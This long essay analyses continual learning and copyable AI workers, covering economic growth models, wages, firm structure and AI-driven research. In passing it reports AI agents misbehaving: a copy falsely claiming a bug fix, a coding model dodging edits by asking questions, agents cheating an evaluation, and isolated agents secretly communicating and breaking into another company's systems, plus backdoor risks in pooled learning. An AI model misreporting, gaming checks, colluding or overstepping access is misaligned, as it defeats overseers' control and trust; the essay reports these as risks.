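Patel thinks AIs will not do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass written notes from one session to the next. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time and writes notes for the next beginner, who does the same in turn. He argues that no matter how many students add to the notes, the last one would not play well on the first try. In his view, experience eventually has to change the student's brain or, for an AI, the model's weights.

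Patel also doubts that context can keep growing as experience accumulates. In Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, the key-value cache uses 320 kilobytes per token of context. The model's weights store only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, or about one 35-millionth as much. Patel thinks this compression helps a learner generalise as well as saving space.

A direct comparison contradicted him on the size of the gains. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library and repairing queries to one financial database. Sixteen copies attempted each task in parallel, and the researchers scored the attempts before any copy could learn from that task. Without learning, the average success rate was 28.8%. It rose to 49.4% when copies could see records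 of earlier successes, but only to 37.0% when the researchers updated an adapter by rewarding success. Using both gave 51.6%, a small gain over records alone given the variation between runs.

Copies with records of earlier successes saved time by looking up less information, but they often skipped checks that the new task needed. On the last database task in one sequence, all 16 copies without records tested a query before submitting an answer, while none of the 16 with records did. Adding training with rewards restored much of the checking.

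In the *CLaaS* experiment, updating a model's weights worked much better than giving it examples in context. The model had to keep following complicated rules while another model tried to talk it out of them. It succeeded 27.2% of the time without learning, 24.1% with examples from earlier conversations in context, and 75.2% with the best method of updating the weights. That improvement took only 100 scenarios, although Patel describes models in training as a million times less efficient than people at learning from data. If that ratio held for all learning on the job, a million copies would together learn about as much from a day's work as one person does.

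The winning method in *CLaaS* was self-distillation, which trains a model to act as it would if it had already seen the feedback. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests, self-distillation on its own did slightly worse than no learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also found that the best method depends on what has changed. When a model moved through three unrelated subjects, one way of improving its instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but the model had lost nearly all of that gain by the end. Distillation preserved old skills better but was slow to replace outdated facts. Trial-and-error training worked best for updating those facts.

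These results fit a narrower version of Patel's argument. Text seems to convey facts and procedures well, such as how a database is laid out, while habits like checking one's work or resisting pressure may require changes to the weights. A language model also differs from a beginner on the saxophone because it already has many of the skills and may need only the local facts. In reply to an earlier version of the argument, the AI newsletter Interconnects said that current tools don't give models enough of a user's recent work, and that memory features will change this rapidly. But none of these experiments tested months of work, and the ones that updated weights used small models.

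People also disagree about how soon large models will learn this way. Transformer reports that OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that recent research has brought learning in the weights closer than most people assume.

### What could follow from continual learning

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI could work alongside someone for a week and, if the user approves of the result, pass what it learned into the shared model. He expects this to make the leading company's advantage compound. The best model would attract the most users and the hardest work, which would teach it the most and improve it further. A company that held a model back would also miss out on this learning. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the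 public in June, and Patel thinks a similar delay in future would mean losing four months of learning.

The size of this advantage depends on how much of the extra experience repeats what the company has already learned. If useful lessons grew only with the square root of usage, a company with four times as many customers would learn twice as much. Cursor's modest gains are useful but wouldn't by themselves stop competitors from catching up. Those gains came from short coding tasks, however, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer but scarcer as agents take on longer tasks.

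Patel also expects customers to find it hard to switch AI providers. A programmer can now start a project with one company's AI and finish it with another's. Once an AI has learned a business over several months, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Customers would anticipate this, but AI companies could offer discounts to those who share their records and withhold the best models from those who don't. This argument is much stronger if the learning is stored in the weights, which the AI company holds, than if it is stored in notes that the customer owns and could give to a competitor's model.

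Patel also predicts more diversity. By his count, there are fewer than five prominent AI minds today, and they are similar because they were trained on similar data. Different experience could make them differ more, which might also reduce their correlated errors. But within one company, pooling everyone's lessons would make the copies more alike again. The more the copies differ, the more each could gain from the others' lessons, but the harder it becomes to merge or distil them. He accepts that pooling separately updated weights may be harder than updating one customer's set, and expects researchers to solve the problem eventually. Distillation makes this plausible for a dozen specialists, but combining thousands of customers' versions would take much more work.

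Separate weights are also expensive to run, because fewer conversations share each set. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 conversations at once to use its chips efficiently. One person with a personal set of weights might use over 100 times as much compute for the same work. Dividing the million copies equally among 400 large customers would give each 2,500, enough to run its own weights efficiently, but dividing them among 100,000 small firms would give each only ten. Patel notes that the problem arises only if the learning doesn't fit into adapters, which let customers share the main weights. The gains in *CLaaS* and in Mirtaheri and colleagues' work came from adapters, so small customers may not need a full set of weights.

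### How errors spread

The methods that spread useful lessons to a million copies also spread false ones. The agents that Asawa and colleagues tested often kept mistaken early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong, and some memory systems stored false generalisations. In one of Mirtaheri and colleagues' coding tasks, a copy with both records and self-distillation claimed to have fixed a different bug, but it changed nothing and submitted an empty answer.

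Training can spread bad habits too. Cursor's model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed and changed the rewards. Each question may have looked reasonable, so the problem was easier to see in the totals than in any one conversation.

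Someone could also plant a falsehood on purpose. Patel asks how a company that pools its users' lessons would stop a user from inserting a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The danger depends on how the copies share what they learn. A false note can mislead every copy that retrieves it, but one bad update in an average of a million has little effect if the server limits the size of each update. If the copies train on pooled records, accurate records should outweigh a single false claim about a common subject. They may not outweigh a backdoor, because no honest user's records would contain the input that triggers it.

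Checking lessons before sharing them reduces the risk. Cursor tests each new version for serious regressions before releasing it, although a test can only find the kinds of failure it was designed to detect. Some systems test a lesson by repeating old tasks. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes this as resource-intensive and often impossible once the environment has changed. Its method instead tests lessons using evidence from new tasks as they arrive.

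A company can also limit the damage by sharing lessons more slowly. If a false lesson reaches all million copies and nobody notices for a day, they could do up to eight million hours of work with it. If the company first tries each lesson on 1% of its copies for a day, that falls to 80,000 hours, but every good lesson also reaches the rest a day late. The delay would hardly matter for a tip on formatting invoices, but a company defending its customers against a new cyberattack might not be able to wait.

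## Put copyable workers into a model of the economy

The United States has about 135 million full-time workers. If the million copies in the running example did the work of a million people, they would add 0.7% to that workforce. Economists often turn labour into output with the Cobb-Douglas production function,

Y = A K^(1−a) L^a,

where Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. In a competitive economy, the exponent a equals the share of income that workers receive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put capital's share in US private business at 42% in 2023, so 0.6 is a reasonable value for a.

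With capital fixed, a million extra workers would raise output by about 0.4%. A million busy copies, which the earlier estimates equate to between 216,000 and 7.2 million people, would raise it by 0.1% to 3%. A hundred million extra workers would raise it by 39%, since (235/135)^0.6 is about 1.39.

Wages would fall by a fifth in that last case, because 235 million workers would be sharing the machines and buildings that 135 million used before. If investors then added 74% more capital to match the extra labour, output would also be 74% higher than at the start, and wages would return to their original level.

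This calculation counts each copy as an average worker, although software can't do manual work, and it takes the number of copies as given. Epoch AI points out that 7 million digital workers would be too few to cause explosive growth even if each could fully replace a person, because the world's workforce is two orders of magnitude larger. But the number of digital workers could grow much faster than the human population, because the world's stock of AI chips has been more than doubling each year.

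If the copies' earnings are spent on chips to run more copies, labour grows along with output, as it does with Karnofsky's Duplicator. Because the extra workers also produce ideas, doubling both capital and labour more than doubles output. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give this as one of three reasons why AI could speed up growth about tenfold. They also examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They found that none ruled out explosive growth, but that together they left too much uncertainty to be highly confident in it.

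### Train once, deploy many

Copying provides another source of increasing returns, because spending more on training a model improves every copy, unlike spending more on a student's education, which improves one person's skills. In March 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how large this effect could be in an analysis for Epoch AI.

Let T be the compute that goes into training a model and I the compute that goes into running it. Output is f(T, I). Erdil and Besiroglu assume that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so

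f(T, I) = g(T) × I.

They also assume that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. For example, training a small model for longer than usual makes it cheaper to run at a given level of performance. In the other direction, a less trained model can make many attempts and keep the best. For any x, then,

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

If c is 1, a developer who cuts training compute to a tenth needs ten times as much running compute to get the same output. Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), and by the first assumption this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

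Someone with twice as many chips can double both I and T, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Output quadruples at c = 1, rises 2.8-fold at c = 0.5, and doubles at c = 0. Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

They then imagine an economy in which AIs make computer chips and every chip goes back to work. A fraction q of the chips, whose total is K, trains models and the rest run them:

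dK/dt = (1 − q) K T^c and dT/dt = qK.

In the first equation, the stock of chips grows at the rate (1 − q)T^c, which keeps rising because training compute keeps accumulating. If c = 1, half the chips are used for training, and K and T both start at one, the stock of chips takes 1.05 units of time to double. The next three doublings take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30 units. In the model, the stock becomes infinite after 3.14 units.

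No real stock of chips can do that, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe several limits. Developers can trade training compute for running compute only over a few orders of magnitude, but the result still holds if the ratio of T to I stays within fixed bounds while both grow. Eventually, more training must stop helping, because producing a token takes at least about one operation. Increasing returns can therefore last for only a limited number of doublings.

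In the model economy, chips also never wear out, there is no other capital, and output is proportional to the number of AI workers. Real chip factories need electricity, chemicals and very precise machines, and adding copies to a project does not speed it up proportionally. Rising output would also push down prices, so four times as many translated documents would be worth less than four times as much. The derivation gives good reason to think that copying adds to returns from scale, but it is little help in predicting how fast a whole economy would grow, because that depends on everything the chips can't make.

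### What a copy earns

Hanson, the author of *The Age of Em*, gave a rule for the pay of copyable workers in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* If factories can make hardware quickly, competition drives the wage for each type of job down to

w = h + C/n + m,

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, C is the cost of training a worker for that job, n is the number of trained copies, and m is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. Hanson had emulations in mind, but the same reasoning applies to copies of an AI model, with the wage going to whoever owns or rents out the copy.

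Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 give a rough idea of h. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that the model can do for $1 to $10.

The second term depends heavily on the number of copies. Suppose teaching a model a profession costs $100 million and the training stays useful for 250 working days. The training then costs 40 cents per copy per day if a million copies use it, and $4,000 if only a hundred do. A common job such as bookkeeping would therefore become cheap to automate much sooner than a rare one, even if both were equally hard for an AI to learn.

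The premium m is largest when few companies compete. If only one company has a model that can do a certain kind of tax work, it can charge almost as much as a human specialist. Once a second company offers an equally good model, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is just high enough to keep both in the market.

The rule limits a person's wage only if customers would accept a copy for all of the work, the law allows it, and enough chips are available at cost h. Chips may well be scarce at first. If companies wanted 50 million digital engineers and the chips could run only 7 million, chip rents would rise until some companies preferred to hire people. Human engineers would keep most of their pay, and chip owners would collect the difference between the rent and the cost of producing the chips. As factories made more chips, the rent would fall towards that cost. Even if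 running costs fell at the slow rate in the earlier table, 2.1-fold a year, $80 would shrink to about $9 in three years.

Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could keep pay higher. But he expects places with such laws to lose business to places without them, and employers to evade the laws by using hidden copies, so enforcement might have to be very harsh. Under his rule, wages could also fall below what a person needs to live on, so most people in his scenario would need assets such as shares or property to survive.

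Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar ceiling for a world in which software can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute. A person can earn at most the value of the compute needed to replicate the hardest work they do. This value is an opportunity cost, which depends on what the same compute could produce elsewhere. Human wages stay above zero because human work frees compute for other uses.

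He also argues that total wages would be no lower than before. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people do now. They would produce as much as they do today, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their wages. If the economy is efficient, the move can't raise total output, so their wages must be at least what they would produce in the zone.

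This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which a hundred million copies cut wages by a fifth. The results differ because people in the zone would need their old machines and buildings, while in the earlier calculation the copies were competing for that capital. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other scarce resources limit output, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if the argument holds, it concerns the sum of all wages, so a translator could lose most of her income while the total rises.

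As compute keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero, though on Restrepo's figures this could take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second, from a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the world's chips. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier, chips would take about 9 to 17 years to catch up, and Restrepo's formula wouldn't require labour's share to fall below half until then. Chips would catch up sooner on tasks that AI has mastered, since models do those with much less compute than a brain is thought to use.

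The transition could be gradual or abrupt. If the software exists but chips are scarce, companies first automate the tasks in each job that need the least compute, and wages change gradually. If chips are plentiful but the software is missing, a wage can stay high until an AI can do the last task in the job, then drop at once to the cost of the compute. An operator that already has hardware for a million copies would face the abrupt case.

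### Tasks that hold the economy back

Economists most often object that an economy needs many different tasks done, and that making some of them free doesn't help much if the others stay slow. A company with unlimited free legal advice still needs someone to repair its roof. Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that disagreement over how much weak links limit output explains most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers.

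The strength of the objection depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti write output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i. When σ is below 1, the exponent on Yᵢ is negative, so a task done in infinite quantity contributes zero to the sum. What remains is the contribution of the other tasks. If the free tasks used to account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

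(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

At an elasticity of 0.5, the outer exponent is 1, so if the tasks that account for 90% of costs become free, output rises at most tenfold. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly software's share of US output | 1.01-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
| One third, roughly all cognitive work | 1.19-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
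| 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 100-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. By their figures, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 2%, and unlimited free cognitive work (the kind of remote work that the million copies can do) would raise it by less than a fifth.

These limits assume that the remaining tasks get no extra people or machines. In practice, some of the accountants and programmers whom AI replaced would take up other work. If all the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), as in Tadepalli's formula for research. Free cognitive work would then raise output by nearly 80% at σ = 0.3, and making 90% of tasks free at σ = 0.5 would raise it a hundredfold. The actual limits probably lie between these two cases. The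 tenfold ceiling applies to the short run, because a tax lawyer can retrain as an electrician but needs years to do it.

The right elasticity is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour as a whole, which may not apply to narrower tasks. *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI labour combine, which its documentation calls quite simplified. In reality, a job can come to depend less on people when it is redesigned, as happened in hotels that once needed a clerk to hand over each key.

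History gives some support to the weak-links view. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stopped growing in 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, however fast the existing machines improved. This suggests that growth came mainly from machines taking over more tasks. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the automation rate is halved, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The same data could also count against the weak-links view, because AI may be the technology that takes over the next set of tasks.

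### From bottlenecks to growth rates

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation possible. If machines improve at the rate they have across private business, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

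A single quantity, Φ, determines which kind of future the model produces. It measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. When almost every task is open to automation, Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x)/3%,

where x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. In their slow version x is 1.7% and Φ is close to 1. In the fast version x is 4% and Φ is about 2. By this formula, growth explodes once x exceeds about 1.75%. The slow version sits almost on the boundary, so a small error in measuring past automation could move the economy from one long-run future to the other. The difference would take decades to appear, because near the boundary growth accelerates very slowly.

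Other economists think growth could take off despite some bottlenecks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove that in their model technology and output grow to infinity in finite time once automation of both production and research passes a threshold. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model published the same year by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also allows a growth singularity with bottlenecks, as long as automation shrinks the set of bottlenecks fast enough. A blog post on the Jones and Tonetti paper, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier than the paper's scenarios allow.

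Restrepo's model gets rid of all the bottlenecks and still has no explosion. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does science, output grows at

g × (1 + 1/β),

where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

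Restrepo's model has no singularity because it takes the growth of compute as given. In the chip-making economy, output becomes new chips, so compute grows faster as the economy gets bigger. The choice between these two assumptions affects the result more than anything about the AI itself. Which one is right depends on whether chip factories, power stations and mines can expand ever faster. Growth can still be very fast without a singularity. If compute grew 20% a year and β were 2, Restrepo's economy would grow 30% a year.

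Bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI more reliably than they slow the harm. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one weak link can be very harmful, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could still do great damage by hacking the financial system. A model in which free software adds 2% to output therefore doesn't show that all the effects of free software would be small.

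### Slow adoption

All these models assume that companies use a new ability soon after it becomes cheaper than a person. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI will transform the economy over decades. Better benchmark scores don't change output until someone builds a product, customers try it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Safety requirements and slow-moving institutions delay the later stages even when the technology is ready.

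Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the invention and AI code editors are the product. Early adopters use the editors to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean that each person has software made to order. Copying helps a lot with the first two stages, because a company can put a finished product on a million computers overnight. It helps less with the last, which requires hospitals or tax offices to change how they work.

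Delay changes yearly growth much more than it changes the final effect on output. If free cognitive work eventually raises output by 19%, as in the table, it adds 3.5 percentage points to yearly growth when the gain is spread over five years, and about 0.6 points when it is spread over thirty.

Spending on AI has so far grown much faster than "over decades" might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. This is good evidence that companies and individuals are buying AI, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a company can pay for AI long before it reorganises a department.

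Firms might also have to adapt less to copyable workers than to earlier technologies. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to be rebuilt, but an AI that could do a whole remote job could use the same email, software and deadlines as the person it replaced. The argument that adoption will be slow is strongest while AI can do only parts of jobs, because someone then has to redesign each job around those parts. New companies could also use copies from the start, with no old habits to change. Neither point would speed up adoption where the obstacle is a licence or a safety test.

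### Copies that do AI research

A million extra workers would make little difference to an economy with 135 million workers, but the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people. If the copies worked on AI, they would outnumber the humans a hundred to one, and their results could make the next copies cheaper or better. AI research also involves little physical work and few customers to persuade. The argument that adoption will be slow is weak here, because the companies that build the models are the first to use them.

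OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October, agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Some researchers used agents very heavily, with bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

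If people did every task that the agents failed and spent no time on the rest, a 46% success rate would make them about 1.9 times as productive (1/(1 − 0.46)). The figure is 4.8 at a 79% success rate and 1.3 at 25%. These estimates leave out the time people have to spend checking the agents' work, which would lower them, and any work agents do that nobody would have had time for, which would raise them.

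eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be credited to agents.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence, concluding that AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up could be from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending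 on the choice of benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If compute used to contribute a third, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast.

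Better algorithms in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra compute requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She stresses that this means researchers who each work ten times as fast, which is worth more than ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain.

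Suppose a million copies multiplied research labour by 101, as in the earlier example, and took no compute away from experiments. By the same reasoning, the rate of algorithmic discovery would rise tenfold, and overall progress would rise about 5.5-fold if half of it had previously come from compute. If the copies also duplicated each other's ideas, with the exponent of 0.5 used earlier, discovery would rise only 3.2-fold and overall progress 2.1-fold. In practice, the copies would also need chips that their owner could otherwise have used for experiments.

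In the research equation introduced earlier, the quality of algorithms, A, grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β, where E is research effort. If better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more copies, E grows in line with A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then keeps accelerating if the benefit of extra effort, λ, exceeds the growing difficulty of finding ideas, β, and slows down if λ is smaller. If half the weight in research effort falls on experiments whose number can't grow, λ/2 has to exceed β for progress to keep accelerating. Neither λ nor β is known well enough to tell whether copies would have this effect, and that uncertainty is the main reason forecasts of AI progress range from months to decades.

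### Observations that would tell the models apart

National output is a poor test of whether people can automate the last few tasks. In the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether they can or not.

Spending on automated work should give an earlier signal. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a tenfold fall in the price of some tasks cuts their share of total spending about 3.2-fold, and spending shifts to the bottlenecks, the tasks whose prices haven't fallen. If the elasticity is 1.5, their share rises about 3.2-fold instead. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue while prices fall is consistent with the second case, but most of it could come from new customers and new abilities. A proper test has to follow the same tasks in the same firms.

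A regular survey could measure how quickly the share of tasks left to people is shrinking. In Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth accelerates mildly over a century if that share shrinks by 1.7% a year, but explodes within decades if it shrinks by 4% a year. To be useful, the survey would have to count a task as automated only when nobody needs to finish or check it.

If the wage rule is right, wages in an occupation that copies can do completely should fall towards the cost of the compute, and fall further as that cost drops. Wages for work that copies can't do should rise if that work is a bottleneck. If wages in the first kind of occupation don't fall even though chips are cheap and plentiful, then law, customers' preferences or slow adoption must be protecting them. Researchers could measure the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as the time between an AI first passing a realistic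 test of a job and firms hiring fewer people for that job.

The chip-making model predicts that the stock of AI chips will double in less and less time as AI takes over more of the work of making them. A steady doubling time would fit Restrepo's assumption better. Developers could estimate the other number in that model, c, by comparing how much paid work they get from AI models with different amounts of training.

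In AI research, a slowdown in compute would be the most informative test. If algorithms kept improving at the new speed, labour would have been the main constraint, and more copies would help a great deal. If algorithmic progress slowed too, the copies' work would have been limited by how quickly experiments could be run. Until then, the 25% success rate on code for serving models may be a better guide than the 46% average, because the part that still needs people eventually limits the speed of the whole research programme.

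## Work out the effects on firms and markets

Growth models usually treat AI copies as extra workers in companies much like today's. But companies may have their present form partly because nobody can copy an employee, so copying AI workers could change the companies too.

### From a human limit to an institution

The first step in working out these changes is to identify a human limit that copying removes. The next is to find an institution that exists because of that limit, and the last is to ask what other reasons there are for the institution to exist. People often skip the last step, but an institution that exists for several reasons may survive the loss of one.

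Copying AI systems could change the chain of command in companies. *Transformative AI and Firms*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, explains that companies send experts only the problems nobody else can solve, because experts have little time and can't put much of what they know into words. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of routine details that "they never get up to us". An AI's skills, including those it can't put into words, are stored in its weights, so a company could copy the weights and assign an expert AI to every case.

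A firm might still not want to use the expert model for every case, because it may cost more to run. Suppose the expert model costs $10 a case, while a small model costs $1 and passes the 5% of cases it can't handle to the expert model. Using the small model first costs $1.50 a case on average. The firm would then keep the hierarchy, but to save compute instead of experts' time.

### Why firms exist, and why they don't multiply

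*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) explains that companies exist because using a market has costs. Without companies, people could in principle still produce everything by buying and selling each other's services, but someone would have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer can't yet say exactly what work it will need.

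Coase also asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that as a firm grows, each further transaction costs more to manage, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise.

Most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. The telephone helps a manager direct a distant office and a buyer deal with a distant supplier. Coase noted that if it cuts the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing, firms will shrink.

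For example, suppose that buying a task on the market costs $10 in searching and contracting, while managing it internally costs $2 plus one cent for every task the firm already manages. The firm stops growing at 800 tasks. If copies halve the internal costs, it grows to 1,800. If they also halve the market cost to $5, it goes back to 800, and if they cut the market cost to $2, it shrinks to 200. So to predict a firm's size, we need to know how much copies reduce the cost of dealing with outsiders as well as the cost of working together internally.

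Unlike living things, firms also can't reproduce. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that evolution requires replication, variation and selection. Companies vary, and markets select among them, but a company that starts a new division can't give it duplicates of the people who made the old one work. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes a similar point about chief executives, who give a company much of its character but can't be copied. Branwen thinks this is why the best-run companies don't take over one industry after another.

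### The automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines a company without this limit, where every worker and manager is an AI that can do almost anything a person can. He developed the essay with Erdil and Besiroglu, and is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

By copying AI systems, Google could have a million engineers as good as its best ones. It could afford to train them in great depth because the cost would be spread across all the copies. It could also copy whole teams, so a group that worked together as well as SpaceX's early staff could take on a thousand projects at once.

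A team may succeed largely because of luck or timing, which its copies wouldn't inherit. But copying makes it easier to tell luck from skill. If 100 copies of a team take on 100 similar projects and 20 succeed, the owner can estimate the team's success rate to within about eight percentage points, as long as the outcomes are independent. A human team might attempt only a few such projects in a career.

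Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. In the automated firm Patel describes, copies of an AI chief executive would replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies could review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. Patel expects this to end the *principal–agent problem*, in which employees pursue aims other than their employer's.

Identical weights may help copies agree with each other, but copying alone doesn't ensure that they do what their owner wants. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an incident during security tests in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages. They then organised an unauthorised intrusion by 700 agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions a group of mathematical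 research agents in which some spread a way to cheat the evaluation while others tried to stop them. If a firm used copies of a single AI manager throughout, that manager's blind spots would also affect every product, whereas a bad middle manager today usually harms one department.

A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would absorb what its copies learned from customers, engineers and markets. He expects almost no miscommunication, because the copies could exchange their internal states directly.

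Today's agents mostly pass each other text, which is much less efficient than direct exchange. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term *contextual transaction cost* for the burden of making one agent's knowledge of a task usable by another. This burden includes the tokens and delay, details lost in summaries, gradual changes in meaning, and the work of checking and supervising. Direct exchange could reduce some of it, but the company would still have to check lessons before sharing them.

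Once expert labour is cheap, it makes sense for firms to use the most compute on decisions where a small improvement is worth a lot. Patel thinks Google could reasonably spend $100 billion a year running its central AI. The AI could simulate how regulators would respond if Google bought eBay, then compare 1,000 alternative strategies.

Spending $100 billion a year on simulations would pay off only if better decisions added more than that to profits. Simulations by one model also share that model's mistakes, so running 1,000 of them may add little. For example, if the model misunderstands regulators, simulating them more often won't correct the error.

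**Selection among copied firms.** An owner could start 100 slightly different copies of a company, close the worst and copy the best. Animal breeders estimate the gain from this kind of selection with the equation

R = h²S,

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit, and R is the improvement in the next generation. If the firms' productivity has a standard deviation of 10%, the best ten of 100 will be about 17% above average. If half of that comes from the AI workforce and half from luck, the next generation will improve by about 9%. If Branwen is right, h² for today's companies is close to zero.

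Repeated gains of 9% would soon add up, but each round would take time because it can take years to find out whether a company makes money, however many chips it has. Ten copies of the best accountancy firm would also have to compete with each other for clients.

### Why one firm might not take over

Patel asks why a firm that can copy any worker would pay another firm for the same work. He expects firms to grow much larger, but he doesn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because a firm's plans need to be tested by something outside it.

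He takes this argument from Branwen, who describes bankruptcy as a very slow way for a company to learn, because it gives only one piece of information, whether the company survived, about billions of decisions. But a company can't easily explain away bankruptcy, whereas its internal measures of success may be badly wrong. A firm with no competitors could follow a mistaken plan for a long time before anyone found out.

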